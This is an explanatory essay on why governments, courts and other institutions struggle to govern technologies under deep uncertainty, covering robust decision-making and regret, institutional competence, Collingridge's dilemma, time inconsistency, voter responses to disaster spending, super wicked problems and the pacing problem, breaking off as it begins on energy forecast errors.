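# The limits of institutions in governing technologies under deep uncertainty

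## What deep uncertainty is and what institutional competence means

Governments, courts and international bodies often make binding rules for new technologies before anyone knows how much harm those technologies may do. With fossil fuels, nuclear waste and advanced artificial intelligence, the possible losses are large, some effects take decades to appear, and experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. Economists and decision analysts have studied choices made without agreed probabilities. Lawyers have studied which tasks a court, a ministry or a parliament can do well and which tasks properly belong to it.

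### Risk and uncertainty

Discussions of deep uncertainty usually start with a distinction from the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for cases where people can measure the chance of an outcome, and "uncertainty" for cases where they cannot. He wanted to explain profit, which he argued comes from uncertainty that no one can measure. A firm that knows the odds of each kind of loss can spread its losses over many ventures and treat them as a fixed cost. Under competition, prices come to include that cost, so nobody earns a profit by bearing it.

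Knight separated three ways of arriving at a probability. A gambler can calculate the chance of throwing a six from how the die is made. An insurer can work out the chance of a fire only by counting the fires among many similar buildings. A manufacturer who is thinking of enlarging a factory can only make an estimate, because the decision is so nearly unique that there are too few similar cases to count.

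Knight thought there was every gradation between the insurer's position and the manufacturer's. He remarked that nothing is wholly unique, so anyone who compares loosely enough can always find some class to put a case in. He also insisted that the manufacturer estimates the odds and then judges how far to trust that estimate.

Regulators of a new technology are usually more like a manufacturer making a one-off decision than an insurer who can calculate odds from many similar cases. If a technology affects the whole atmosphere, for example, they have no comparable planets from which to tabulate results.

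### Deep uncertainty

Knight's manufacturer decides alone, whereas *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the American research institute RAND, concerns decisions that many parties share and that reach decades ahead. It defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: how the system works, how probable its possible states are, or how to value the outcomes.

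People who disagree about how the system works disagree about the model itself. Lempert and colleagues give the example of World3, a computer model of population and industrial growth. Its critics objected that it treated people's ability to foresee a collapse and act to prevent it far too simply. Engineers can settle such a dispute by repeatedly comparing a model's predictions with data, but the data needed to test a model of the next hundred years do not exist yet.

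People who accept the same model may still disagree about the probabilities that go into it. Research can sometimes reduce this disagreement. Scientists might, for instance, reach a consensus on climate sensitivity, the amount of warming that follows from a given rise in greenhouse gases. Lempert and colleagues doubt that a similar consensus is possible on the chance that some new technology will make cutting emissions much cheaper.

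Two ministers with identical forecasts can still hold different values, and so disagree about how much income to give up now to protect people from a flood in 2090. They can't settle that disagreement by measuring anything.

The definition also covers both ignorance and disagreement, which call for different remedies. More research may help people who do not know, but it may do little for parties who are already confident and interpret the same evidence differently.

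*The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) reports that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, now uses almost the same wording. The article also cautions that deep uncertainty applies to particular questions rather than to a whole subject such as climate change. For example, climate scientists can project the average global temperature far more accurately than extreme rainfall in a single river basin, which is what a flood planner needs to know about.

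Uncertainty comes in degrees. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe a scale devised by W. E. Walker and colleagues. Just below full certainty, statistics describe the uncertainty adequately. Further down, people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Below that, they have little scientific basis even for the list, and at the bottom they are unaware of what they are missing.

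### An example with two policies

Suppose a government must choose between two policies for a new technology. Policy A lets the technology spread quickly, and Policy B slows its spread. Three futures are possible, and the numbers are net benefits to the country in whatever unit the government prefers.

| | Mild future | Middle future | Severe future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of A | 10 | 4 | −20 |
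| Payoff of B | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Regret of A | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Regret of B | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The standard method is to multiply each payoff by the probability of its future, add up the results for each policy, and compare these expected values. One analyst gives the three futures probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Policy A is then worth 6 + 1.2 − 2 = 5.2, and policy B is worth 2.4 + 0.9 + 0 = 3.3. A second analyst gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Now A is worth 5 + 1.2 − 4 = 2.2 and B is worth 2.9, so the advice reverses. With the middle future fixed at 0.3, B becomes the better choice when the probability of the severe future rises above about 0.17. If nothing like the severe future has ever happened, it is hard to see what evidence would show that 0.2 is right and 0.1 is wrong.

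The lower half of the table uses a different measure. The regret of a policy in a given future is the gap between its payoff there and the best payoff that any available policy would have had there. Lempert and colleagues, following the statistician L. J. Savage, write it as

Regret(*j*, *f*) = max over *j′* of Performance(*j′*, *f*) − Performance(*j*, *f*),

where *j* is the policy under examination, *f* is the future, and *j′* runs through all the policies on offer. They repeat the calculation for each way of valuing outcomes that the parties hold. In the severe future the best available payoff is 0, from B, so A has a regret of 0 − (−20) = 20. That is the largest regret A can have. The largest for B is 6, in the mild future.

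Lempert and colleagues call a policy robust if it has small regret across a wide range of plausible futures and several ways of valuing the results. B is the more robust of the two policies here. Whether it is robust enough depends on what counts as small, and Mogensen and Thorstad could find no guidance on that in the literature. A government that will tolerate a regret of at most 5 can accept neither policy in the table and must look for a third.

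A robust policy does worse than the best alternative in the futures that turn out well. If the mild future arrives, the country gets 4 when it could have had 10, and in the middle future it gets 3 when it could have had 4. The first analyst gives those two futures a combined probability of 0.9, so on those figures the cautious government will seem in hindsight to have given up a better result nine times out of ten. Lempert and colleagues accept that some people will reasonably refuse this trade-off, such as an entrepreneur who cares mostly about the few futures with enormous gains. They think most people who make long-term public policy worry more about losses.

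Turning the table into a mechanical rule would be a mistake. Savage's own rule, minimax regret, is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, and Lempert and colleagues list several faults in it. The rule can be far too sensitive to improbable disasters. In the example, it favours B even if the severe future has a one-in-a-million chance, because the calculation does not use probabilities. The rule also takes no account of how many people hold a given view.

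The ranking can also depend on which other policies are considered. Suppa reckless policy C, with payoffs of 30, 4 and −100, is added. The best payoff in the mild future is now 30, so the largest regret of B rises to 26 while that of A stays at 20. A now ranks above B, although neither policy has changed and C, with a regret of 100, is not a serious candidate. A lobby that wanted A could propose C just to change the ranking.

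Lempert and colleagues therefore use regret mainly to search for futures in which a policy fails. A computer runs each policy through hundreds or even millions of futures, and people then revise the policy or openly accept its weaknesses.

### Can a rational decider always assign probabilities?

Some philosophers would say that these methods are unnecessary. Mogensen and Thorstad give the example of John Broome's advice on climate policy. Broome grants that the evidence does not fix the probabilities, but argues that policymakers should use their best guesses and maximise expected value, because the theory behind that method is so well founded. Knight's example of the manufacturer gives this view some support, since the manufacturer managed to estimate the odds in a unique case. A stronger version of the argument is that a government that picks B has acted much as if the severe future had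 a probability above 0.17, so it might as well state a probability that others can dispute.

A policy that is best under someone's best-guess probabilities may be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence does not rule out. Mogensen and Thorstad regard this as the main worry behind the interest in robustness.

The other answer is that a person has only one set of beliefs to consult, however shaky, while an institution has to act on the beliefs of many people who disagree. It could average them. Averaging the two analysts' probabilities puts the severe future at 0.15, and A wins by 3.7 to 3.1. But the second analyst, who wants B, can foresee this and report 0.25 for the severe future and 0.45 for the mild one. The averages then become 0.175 and 0.525, and B wins by 3.0 to 2.95. Lempert and colleagues expect contending parties to do this, choosing the probabilities that best support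 the position they already hold. Weighting the analysts unequally does not help much, because the parties then argue about the weights.

Critics of the standard method add that it tempts honest advisers as well. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* reports that if policy must rest on an agreed prediction, advisers have a reason to appear more confident than their evidence allows. The alternative is to seek agreement on what to do without trying to resolve the underlying disagreement. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still holds that searching for predictions can be counterproductive, and that decision-makers can manage uncertainty through the actions they choose.

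This is a good reply to the idea that an institution can consult its probabilities as a person does, but a weaker defence of robustness itself. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that a measure of robustness looks suspiciously like a probability. If analysts score policies by the share of futures in which they do acceptably well, they get the same ranking as someone who treats every future as equally likely and counts only success or failure. Mogensen and Thorstad think defenders of robustness may be able to answer this worry. Even so, someone has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, and that is already a rough judgement of likelihood.

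Thorstad's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* treats formal planning methods of this kind as procedures for reaching a decision, without claiming that they define a correct one. He thinks they suit institutions because institutions deliberate collectively, face higher stakes than individuals and have a greater need to explain themselves. On this view, Broome could be right about what makes a choice correct, and a ministry could still do well to compare regrets. People normally trust a procedure because of its results, but Mogensen and Thorstad observe that these tools are too recent for anyone to have seen the long-run results of decisions made with them.

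### Two senses of competence

Whatever the method, someone must choose which futures to consider, how much regret to tolerate and how to value gains and losses. Lawyers use the word "competence" for both a body's ability to make such choices well and its authority to make them.

A 2014 British case shows the difference between the rightful authority to make a judgement and the ability to make it well. The Home Secretary had refused entry to Maryam Rajavi, a dissident Iranian politician who was to address members of Parliament, predicting that Iran would react badly and British interests would suffer. The Supreme Court held by four to one that this was a justified interference with freedom of expression. Its press summary gives two reasons for respecting the government's prediction. The separation of powers gives the executive the authority to make such judgements, and the executive is better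 able to make them because it has more specialised experience and a wider range of advice.

Public Law for Everyone's *Human rights, proportionality and the judicial function* (2014) traces arguments about ability and authority through the judgments. On ability, Lord Sumption, in the majority, said that the judges had "no experience and no material" that would justify preferring a more hopeful assessment to the Foreign Office's. He also held, as a matter of authority, that where a prediction may prove wrong, people whom the political process can remove should be responsible for it. Lord Kerr, who dissented, was prepared in principle to respect the government's view of the risk, but not its view of how much the right to free expression should weigh.

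The two senses of competence are hard to separate in practice. Lord Kerr discounted Iran's likely reaction because he thought it would be unreasonable, although an unreasonable reaction can do just as much damage. Public Law for Everyone concludes that his view of the court's authority had affected his view of the facts.

Other legal writing also pairs the two. Public Law for Everyone's *Judicial Power in Normative, Institutional and Doctrinal Perspective* (2015) reports the legal philosopher John Finnis's argument that courts should avoid certain tasks, partly because they would probably do them badly and partly because the tasks are not theirs in principle. *Institutional Approaches to Judicial Restraint* (2008) is about how courts can identify questions beyond both their capacity and their legitimacy.

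The invented example shows the same division. Estimating that policy A would lead to a loss of 20 in the severe future requires ability, and a panel of engineers may be best placed to do it. Deciding whether a likely gain of 10 justifies exposing the country to that loss requires authority, which the engineers do not have. Giving the whole decision to whoever forecasts best would settle who has authority without any discussion of it.

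### When a failing is a limit

A limit of an institution is a failing that persists even when its officials are able and well meaning. An inspector taking a bribe or a minister ignoring a good briefing is an ordinary failure, because a better inspector or minister would put things right. The legal scholar Paul Yowell argues, in the Judicial Power Project's summary, that the institutional setting of courts lacks basic capacities for the moral and empirical reasoning involved in reviewing legislation against abstract constitutional rights. If Yowell is right, appointing cleverer judges will not solve the problem. Cleverer judges in the Rajavi case would still have lacked the Foreign Office's staff and sources.

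A limit in this sense is specific to an institution's design, and a different design may move it. Parliament could give the court its own diplomatic advisers, but the court would then begin to resemble a second foreign ministry, which would raise the question of authority again. Some limits are harder to move. The government with two honest analysts and no agreed probability for the severe future would not solve its problem by dismissing either of them.

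A bad outcome alone proves very little. A government that chose policy A on the first analyst's figures, and then met the severe future, may have reasoned well and been unlucky. It could also have chosen A carelessly and still done well if the future had been mild. A failing that recurs under different officials and parties is better evidence of a limit, provided we can also explain why it recurs. For example, nobody may be able to predict what the decision depends on, or the knowledge may arrive too late to use.

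## How scholars explain why institutions fall short

Political scientists, economists and lawyers have tried to explain why governments handle slow and uncertain dangers badly, and their explanations call for different remedies. For example, a law that binds future governments to one plan may be the right remedy when a ministry can predict a harm but keeps abandoning its plans, though it may make things worse when the ministry cannot predict the harm.

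The five limits below are meant to make these explanations easier to compare. None of these scholars uses this division, and some of their accounts belong under more than one heading. A town considering a flood barrier could face all five limits.

| Limit | What goes wrong | The town and its barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The institution cannot predict or estimate what its decision depends on | Nobody can say how high the river will rise in 2090 |
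| Timing | Early on, people know too little to choose a rule; later, the technology is too entrenched to change cheaply | By the time the flood records settle the question, thousands of houses stand on the flood plain |
| Constancy | The institution cannot keep to a course over the decades the problem lasts | A later council stops paying for maintenance |
| Coordination | Separate authorities would each gain from joint action but do not deliver it | Every town on the river waits for the others to give up land for storing floodwater |
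| Capacity | The institution lacks the staff, information, money or legal powers the task needs | The town has one engineer and no power to stop building upstream |

In *Three Challenges for Long-Term Decision-Making in Democracies*, MacKenzie, Setälä and Kyllönen (2025) divide the problem differently, by asking how a democracy can include people who do not exist yet, how it can know what they would want, and what reason present voters have to care. Their scheme draws more attention to the absence of future people from politics, and less to whether an authority has the powers and staff to carry out its decisions.

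### Knowledge: small steps and dead ends

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959) that officials cannot follow the method textbooks recommended. Under this method, an official in charge of inflation would have to list and rank every value at stake, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, then list every possible policy and work out which best served that ranking. Lindblom called this the root method, because it starts from fundamentals each time. Nobody has the information or time to do this, and citizens disagree about the ranking.

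In practice, officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, pick one, see what happens and choose again. Lindblom called this the branch method and thought officials should use it. It relies much less on theory, since an official only has to predict the effect of a small change. Mistakes are usually small too, and the next step can correct them. People who disagree about values can still agree on a particular change. Lindblom's example was the extension of old-age insurance in the United States, which liberals wanted because it strengthened federal welfare programmes and conservatives wanted because it weakened union demands for private pensions.

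Analysts using the branch method deliberately leave out many consequences. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, Lindblom's answer was that every important interest has a watchdog somewhere in the political system, so another agency will raise whatever one agency neglects. This is plausible for farmers or small savers, but much less so for people who will be alive in 2090, because they have no agency or lobby of their own.

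Yehezkel Dror, an early critic of making policy in small steps, argued in 1964 that this works only if present policy is fairly satisfactory, the problem stays much the same, and the means of dealing with it stay much the same. A new technology can break all three conditions.

The engineer Granger Morgan made a related argument about climate policy in a 2015 talk, *Muddling through on climate policy*, and a 2016 article, *Climate policy needs more than muddling*. He thought small steps might be the best anyone could do in the short term, but he worried about where they lead. To stabilise the climate, the world has to cut greenhouse gas emissions by about 90 per cent or more, while the US Environmental Protection Agency's target at the time was a 30 per cent cut from 2005 levels. A measure that achieves the first 30 per cent may be useless for the rest, and by then companies and regulators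 will have organised themselves around it.

One of Morgan's examples was aviation. A committee of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport, had drafted a scheme that put lighter demands on small, new and fast-growing airlines. Such a scheme is easier to agree on than a single charge on emissions, but it would create complicated formulas that the industry would later have to undo to reach its own goal of halving emissions by 2050. Another example was small gas-fired plants that supply both heat and electricity. They save fuel now, but Morgan feared they would commit their owners to natural gas unless engineers also developed biogas or hydrogen to replace it.

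Other work also questions whether partial measures lead to complete solutions. *Policymaking Under Pressure* argues against expecting piecemeal measures by American states to become the foundation for a comprehensive national policy. Carleton University's *Dead-End Pathways*, a screening tool for decision-makers, starts with the question of whether an option could ever eliminate emissions from the system it is meant to clean up.

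Lindblom could answer that avoiding dead ends requires knowing the way, and that he recommended small steps because people don't know it. The organisers of a follow-up meeting, in Carnegie Mellon University's *Summary of a Workshop on Identifying and Avoiding Potential Dead Ends* (2016), thought that deep cuts in emissions would require major innovation, which is hard to plan around. Morgan's own list shows the difficulty. In 2015 he wanted the government to back carbon capture and small nuclear reactors, and he stressed the environmental damage done by wind, solar and hydropower, but solar and wind have since supplied most of the world's new generating capacity. His advice that states stop requiring a share of renewable power and limit carbon instead has held up better, because a carbon limit would have worked whichever technology succeeded.

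Aaron Wildavsky, another political scientist, drew a more general conclusion from the same ignorance. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted anticipation, predicting and preventing particular dangers, with resilience, coping with dangers after they appear. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) summarises his argument that efforts to prevent predicted risks often use up the capacity needed to deal with unexpected ones.

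Whether general reserves protect a country better than targeted barriers depends on how many hazards it has foreseen, as an invented example shows. A country faces ten equally likely hazards, each of which would do 10 units of damage. It can spend its whole budget on barriers that fully stop the hazards it has foreseen, or on hospitals, reserves and emergency crews that halve the damage from any hazard. If it has foreseen three of the ten, the barriers prevent 30 units of damage across all ten hazards and the general reserve prevents 50. If it has foreseen six, the barriers prevent 60 and the reserve still prevents 50. Wildavsky accepted that anticipation makes sense when people can predict a danger and know what to do about it, but he thought they overestimate how often both conditions are met.

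The example also shows where his case is weakest. If one of the ten hazards would destroy the country along with its reserves, the country could not halve the damage, recover or learn from it. Resilience is a good policy for many ordinary failures, but anyone who relies on it has to predict that none of the unforeseen dangers is of this kind.

### Timing: Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that timing limits society's control over technology. Society can easily change a technology while it is new, but nobody yet knows what its social effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is often so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. Cars are the usual example. A government could easily have restricted them in 1900 but had little reason to. By the time it had reason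 to, suburbs, supermarkets and people's working lives depended on them.

Most later work has tried to escape the dilemma by predicting effects earlier. Van de Poel lists several research programmes of this kind and thinks they have limits, partly because they draw attention to lurid and unlikely scenarios. For example, he says the "grey goo" story, in which tiny self-copying robots consume the planet, distracted people from more pressing questions about nanotechnology.

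Collingridge's remedy was to assume that a decision may be wrong and make it easy to correct. A planner who follows him deliberately looks for errors, prefers small units with short lead times, and keeps alternatives available. Suppose a utility expects to need 1,000 megawatts of new capacity in ten years. It can order one large plant that takes ten years to build and costs one unit per megawatt, or add 100 megawatts a year from small plants that cost 1.2 units per megawatt. If demand stops growing after four years, a utility that chose small plants has spent 480 units on 400 megawatts, while one that chose the large plant has a half-built plant and a commitment of 1,000 units. If the forecast turns out right, the small plants cost 1,200 units instead of 1,000, and critics will call the difference waste.

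So flexibility requires sacrifices that may bring no benefit to the people who make them. A more serious difficulty is that even a technology that is easy to abandon can have effects that are hard to reverse. If a country closed a coal plant tomorrow, the carbon dioxide the plant had already emitted would stay in the air for centuries. Collingridge's advice also treats the public as subjects in an experiment. Van de Poel accepts this description and looks for conditions that would make the experiment acceptable. He rejects requiring informed consent from everyone affected, because any one person could then veto the experiment, however large the benefits to others.

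The history of leaded petrol suggests that the dilemma is less strict than it sounds. Public-health experts warned about lead in petrol at a conference in 1925, when the product was only a few years old. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Governments did eventually remove an entrenched technology, and for much of the delay they had a warning but preferred the industry's assurances. Blaming the timing limit for a late rule therefore requires checking what officials knew and when.

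### Constancy: plans that do not last

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in "Rules Rather than Discretion" (1977) that a government can fail to carry out a good plan even if it stays in power and its goals don't change. This problem, called time inconsistency, arises when the plan that was best at the start is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. One of their examples was a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built.

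Suppose that living on the plain is worth 3 to the people who would move there, that they would lose 8 to floods if the plain had no levee, and that a levee would cost taxpayers 5. The government announces that it will never build one. If people believe this, they stay away, because they would gain 3 and lose 8, and the country ends up with 0. But once houses stand on the plain, a government that cares about its citizens will spend 5 rather than let them lose 8. People can foresee this, so they move in and gain 3, the taxpayers lose 5, and the country ends up with −2.

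The government makes the best available choice at each stage and still gets a worse result than if it had committed itself in advance. Kydland and Prescott concluded that it should follow fixed rules, in this case a law against building on the flood plain. The same problem arises when a government promises to introduce a carbon tax in fifteen years so that firms will invest in clean power now. Firms may expect a future government to drop the tax when motorists object, and so decide not to invest.

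A fixed rule has a drawback when knowledge is poor. If engineers later find that the plain hardly ever floods, the law forgoes a gain of 3 each time it keeps someone out. But when a government departs from its plan, outsiders cannot always tell whether it has learned something or given in to pressure. An adaptive policy states in advance what officials will monitor and what change will follow, which is meant to let the government act on what it learns without giving in to pressure. Someone must still enforce the policy against a government that would rather not make the change.

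Elections add a simpler difficulty. Even the most far-sighted leaders "cannot bind their successors" (Boston 2014, *Governing for the Future*). *The obligation to long-term governance* (Düvel and Schmidt 2026) defines long-term problems as avoidable harms that people can foresee today but that appear mainly after about 20 years or more. Preventing them takes sustained effort from successive groups of officials, any of whom can easily thwart it. Todd La Porte and Ann Keller, who study nuclear waste, call this missing steadiness institutional constancy. Even a single government may make little progress. *Navigating the future* (Sardo, Kuppler and Scheer 2025) cites Germany's 2023 heating law, which parliament passed only after weakening the demands on homeowners in a dispute over costs.

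Some democracies do accept costs now for benefits decades later, though, and the political scientist Alan Jacobs tried to explain why in *Governing for the Long Term* (2011). He compared pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States over roughly a century. Boston summarises the three conditions under which Jacobs expects such an investment:

- Politicians are fairly safe from losing office over it.
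- Political elites generally agree that the policy will bring long-term social returns and that the risk of failure is low.
- The well-organised groups that would bear the cost find the investment appealing enough, given what else the political system would let them obtain.

Canada's 1997 pension reform fits this account quite well. The government raised contributions from 6 per cent of covered earnings to 9.9 per cent by 2003 and put the surplus into an investment fund. The opposition was divided, so the government had little to fear at the next election, and actuaries could show fairly convincingly what would happen to the scheme without the reform.

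But pensions are an unusually favourable case, because actuaries know how many people have been born and can estimate how long they will live, much as Knight's insurer can count fires. When a new technology is deeply uncertain, Jacobs's second condition fails almost by definition, so his theory would predict little investment even from a secure government with cooperative interest groups. Electoral safety also leaves politicians free to neglect the future as well as to protect it.

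#### Do voters punish foresight?

Politicians need less protection from voters if voters reward prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether they do, using almost all of the 3,141 counties in the United States and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they recorded federal spending in the three years before an election on disaster relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control. They looked at whether the president's party did better in a county after more spending, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for the national swing in each election.

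Relief spending won votes, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one additional vote for every $27,000 of relief. In line with these incentives, the government budgeted an average of $3.05 billion a year for relief and $195 million for preparedness.

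Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage in the next four-year election cycle and about $15 in total, after allowing for interest and the gradual decay of the projects. Other writers often repeat the $15 figure, but the estimate behind it has enough statistical error that the $7 could plausibly be anything from under $2 to about $13. The $15 is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, so further projects might prevent less damage.

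Voters in Healy and Malhotra's study seem to have responded to money that they or their neighbours received. The clearest difference was that they rewarded relief payments to individuals but not collective relief, such as grants for clearing debris. The word "myopic" in the paper's title suggests another explanation, that voters ignore preparedness because its benefits come late. The tests do not support it. Voters gave no credit even for preparedness projects that began and finished within one presidential term, and relief in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years.

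Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters do not value prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 per cent wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief, and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Support held up after respondents read opposing arguments. State and local ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other ballot measures.

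The two studies measure different things and can both be right. Gilens and colleagues surveyed people's preferences after describing the choice to them, whereas Healy and Malhotra studied election results, which depend on the news that reaches voters. Relief follows a disaster that everybody has heard of, but few voters learn that a culvert has been widened. Gilens and colleagues also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than about prevention. If they are right, much of the failure comes from poor publicity and politicians' mistaken beliefs about voters, and a government could correct both without insulating anyone from elections. However, their respondents did not have to give up a relief cheque to get a levee, and Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that the cheque matters a good deal to voters.

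### Coordination: super wicked problems

Governments can fail to solve a problem that crosses borders even when each of them is patient and well informed. Suppose that each of ten countries can cut its emissions at a cost of 6, and that every cut brings a benefit of 1 to each of the ten. If all ten act, each pays 6 and gains 10, for a net gain of 4. But each country's own cut costs it 6 and brings it a benefit of only 1. Unless some authority can make the others act too, a country does better to wait and benefit from their cuts.

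Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012), in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, call climate change "super wicked" because time is running out, the people who cause the problem are also trying to solve it, the central authority needed to address it is weak or missing, and policymakers discount the future irrationally. The term builds on the "wicked problems" that the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described in 1973. Rittel and Webber listed ten characteristics of these problems, including that they have no definitive formulation, that each is essentially unique, and that nobody can learn about them by trial and error because every attempt has significant consequences.

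Levin and colleagues recommend that governments constrain their own future behaviour with policies that are hard to undo and that gain support over time. According to a summary by the International Public Policy Association (IPPA), Levin's co-author Benjamin Cashore looks for policy levers that are "easy to pull" but "hard to reverse". Support for wind and solar power is the model case. According to the World Resources Institute's *Breaking Carbon Lock-In through Innovation and Decline*, early subsidies gave firms and workers a material interest in clean energy, and these groups later campaigned for stronger climate policy. Collingridge treated lock-in as a problem, but in this case it helps keep a good policy in place.

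This advice conflicts with Collingridge's, since he would make decisions easy to correct and Levin and colleagues would make some of them hard to reverse. Which is better depends on how confident people can be about the direction. Few analysts doubt that emissions must fall, so a hard-to-reverse limit on emissions is unlikely to be a mistake, but a similar commitment to a particular technology is much riskier. For example, farmers loyally support the American requirement to blend corn ethanol into petrol, though researchers still dispute whether it reduces emissions at all.

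Critics of the wicked-problem idea doubt that many problems fit the category. Peters and Tarpey (2019), in *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, surveyed policy experts and found that they saw few problems, if any, as having all the attributes of a wicked one. Newman and Head, in *Wicked tendencies in policy problems*, use three cases in which scientific knowledge was central to the dispute to question whether such problems form a separate class. The Institute for Futures Studies' *The wicked, wicked problems* argues that Rittel and Webber's 1973 criteria rest on an outdated picture of social science. It cites the field experiments on poverty that won Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee a Nobel prize. Rittel and Webber's followers might have expected that nobody could learn about poverty by trial and error.

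The survey recorded opinions, so it cannot settle how many wicked problems exist, and it covered the older list of attributes rather than the four that Levin and colleagues added. But it weakens any argument that relies on the label alone, such as "this problem is wicked, so normal policy analysis will fail". Peters and Tarpey still think that particular attributes can help people understand a problem and design a response. The four super wicked features are more useful when considered separately. Where central authority is weak, for instance, governments need a treaty or a substitute for one, and Charles Sabel and David Victor have argued that they can start with local experiments before either is in place.

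Some political scientists also doubt that coordination is the main obstacle. In "Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma" (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued that governments do not behave as the ten-country example predicts. Many adopt climate policies without waiting for others, and many reject them for domestic reasons. On this view, the choice depends on whether the industries that would gain from a policy have more influence than those that would lose, so a treaty that solved the coordination problem would leave much of the domestic conflict unresolved.

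### Capacity: the pacing problem

Lawyers use the phrase "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules that govern it. A 2011 book of that name, edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, did much to popularize the phrase. A legislature can take years to notice a problem, draft a bill, assemble a majority and, often, wait for an agency to write detailed rules and consult on them. Drafters also describe the technology as it exists when they write, and that description goes out of date.

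In 1986, the US Congress allowed investigators to obtain emails without a full search warrant if a provider had stored them for more than 180 days. Storage was expensive and people rarely left messages on a server that long, so lawmakers treated old ones as more or less abandoned. Twenty years later, ordinary people kept years of private correspondence online, and the same statute let investigators obtain nearly all of it without a full warrant.

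The pacing problem is distinct from Collingridge's dilemma, though the two are easy to confuse. A legislature that could amend its laws in a week would largely escape the pacing problem, but it would still face the dilemma because it would not know early on what to enact. More staff, technical advisers and delegated powers can help with pacing, so the pacing problem is mainly one of capacity.

The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses has objected to the idea that law is in a race with technology. Most law doesn't need to keep up, because rules against fraud or negligence apply to new tools as they did to old ones. In her account, technological change causes four kinds of problems: a new activity may need its own rule, people may be unsure how an old rule applies, a rule may cover too much or too little, or it may become obsolete. A legislature can look for these problems without trying to move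 as fast as engineers.

Legislatures can also be slow to act when they have the capacity to do so, know about a problem and have a bill ready. In 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to require warrants for old emails, but the Senate never passed the bill. A federal appeals court had already held in 2010, in *United States v. Warshak*, that the Constitution required a warrant, which fixed the problem at least in that court's region.

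### Komesar: compared with what?

The legal scholar Neil Komesar warned in *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994) that evidence of one institution doing badly shows nothing about whether another would do better. The emails alone therefore do not show that courts handle new technology better than legislatures do. Someone who wants to move a decision from a legislature to a court, or from a regulator to the market, has to examine how the second institution would handle the same task.

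Komesar argued that the same conditions often weaken markets, courts and the political process alike. Suppose that a factory's smoke costs each of 1,000 households $50 a year and that a filter would cost the factory $20,000 a year. The households lose $50,000 in total, so the filter is worth installing. They could each pay the factory $20 to install it, but nobody has enough at stake to organise the collection. A lawsuit would cost far more than any household could recover. Few people will campaign at the town hall over $50, while the factory can afford a lobbyist. If a single neighbour lost the whole $50,000, she could bargain, sue or lobby with a good chance of success. Much of the outcome therefore depends on how many people are affected and how complex the issue is, whichever institution handles it.

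His approach is demanding, and it may give no clear answer where nobody can estimate how well any institution will perform. Defenders of the status quo can also use it to delay change by asking for a comparison that nobody can complete. But the evidence on disasters shows why he insisted on comparing institutions. Voters give presidents no credit for preparedness, but leaving protection to private insurance may not work better. Healy and Malhotra report that only 20 to 27 per cent of households in high-risk flood areas had flood insurance between 1992 and 1997. They add that government relief often makes up for the missing cover, so some of those households may have expected the government to help them, like the people on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain.

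## Official energy forecasts and their record

Governments rely on official projections of energy use when they decide on power stations, pipelines and climate targets. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the energy department's statistics office, publishes the *Annual Energy Outlook* for the United States. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which industrial countries set up after the 1973 oil crisis, publishes the *World Energy Outlook*. Both series go back decades, so researchers can compare old editions with what happened and see how severe the limits of knowledge are in practice.

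### How the agencies build a projection

EIA analysts begin with a reference case, which assumes that current laws stay as they are. If a tax credit for wind farms is due to expire in two years, it expires in the reference case, even if Congress has renewed it several times. The analysts enter this and other assumptions, such as economic growth and the cost of equipment, into a computer model, which calculates how much fuel and electricity people will buy each year and at what price. They then change a few assumptions, such as the oil price, and run the model again. They don't assign probabilities to the resulting scenarios.

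The IEA's main scenarios all use the same assumptions about population and economic growth. In its exploratory scenarios, analysts start from today's policies and project where they lead. The best known of these is the Stated Policies Scenario, which also includes policies that governments have formally proposed but not yet adopted. In its normative scenarios, analysts start from a goal, such as net zero emissions by 2050, and work backwards to what countries would have to do to reach it.

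### Ranges from past errors

A government deciding whether to approve a gas terminal needs to know how far the projected price might be from the real one. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested whether the EIA's past errors could be used to estimate that difference.

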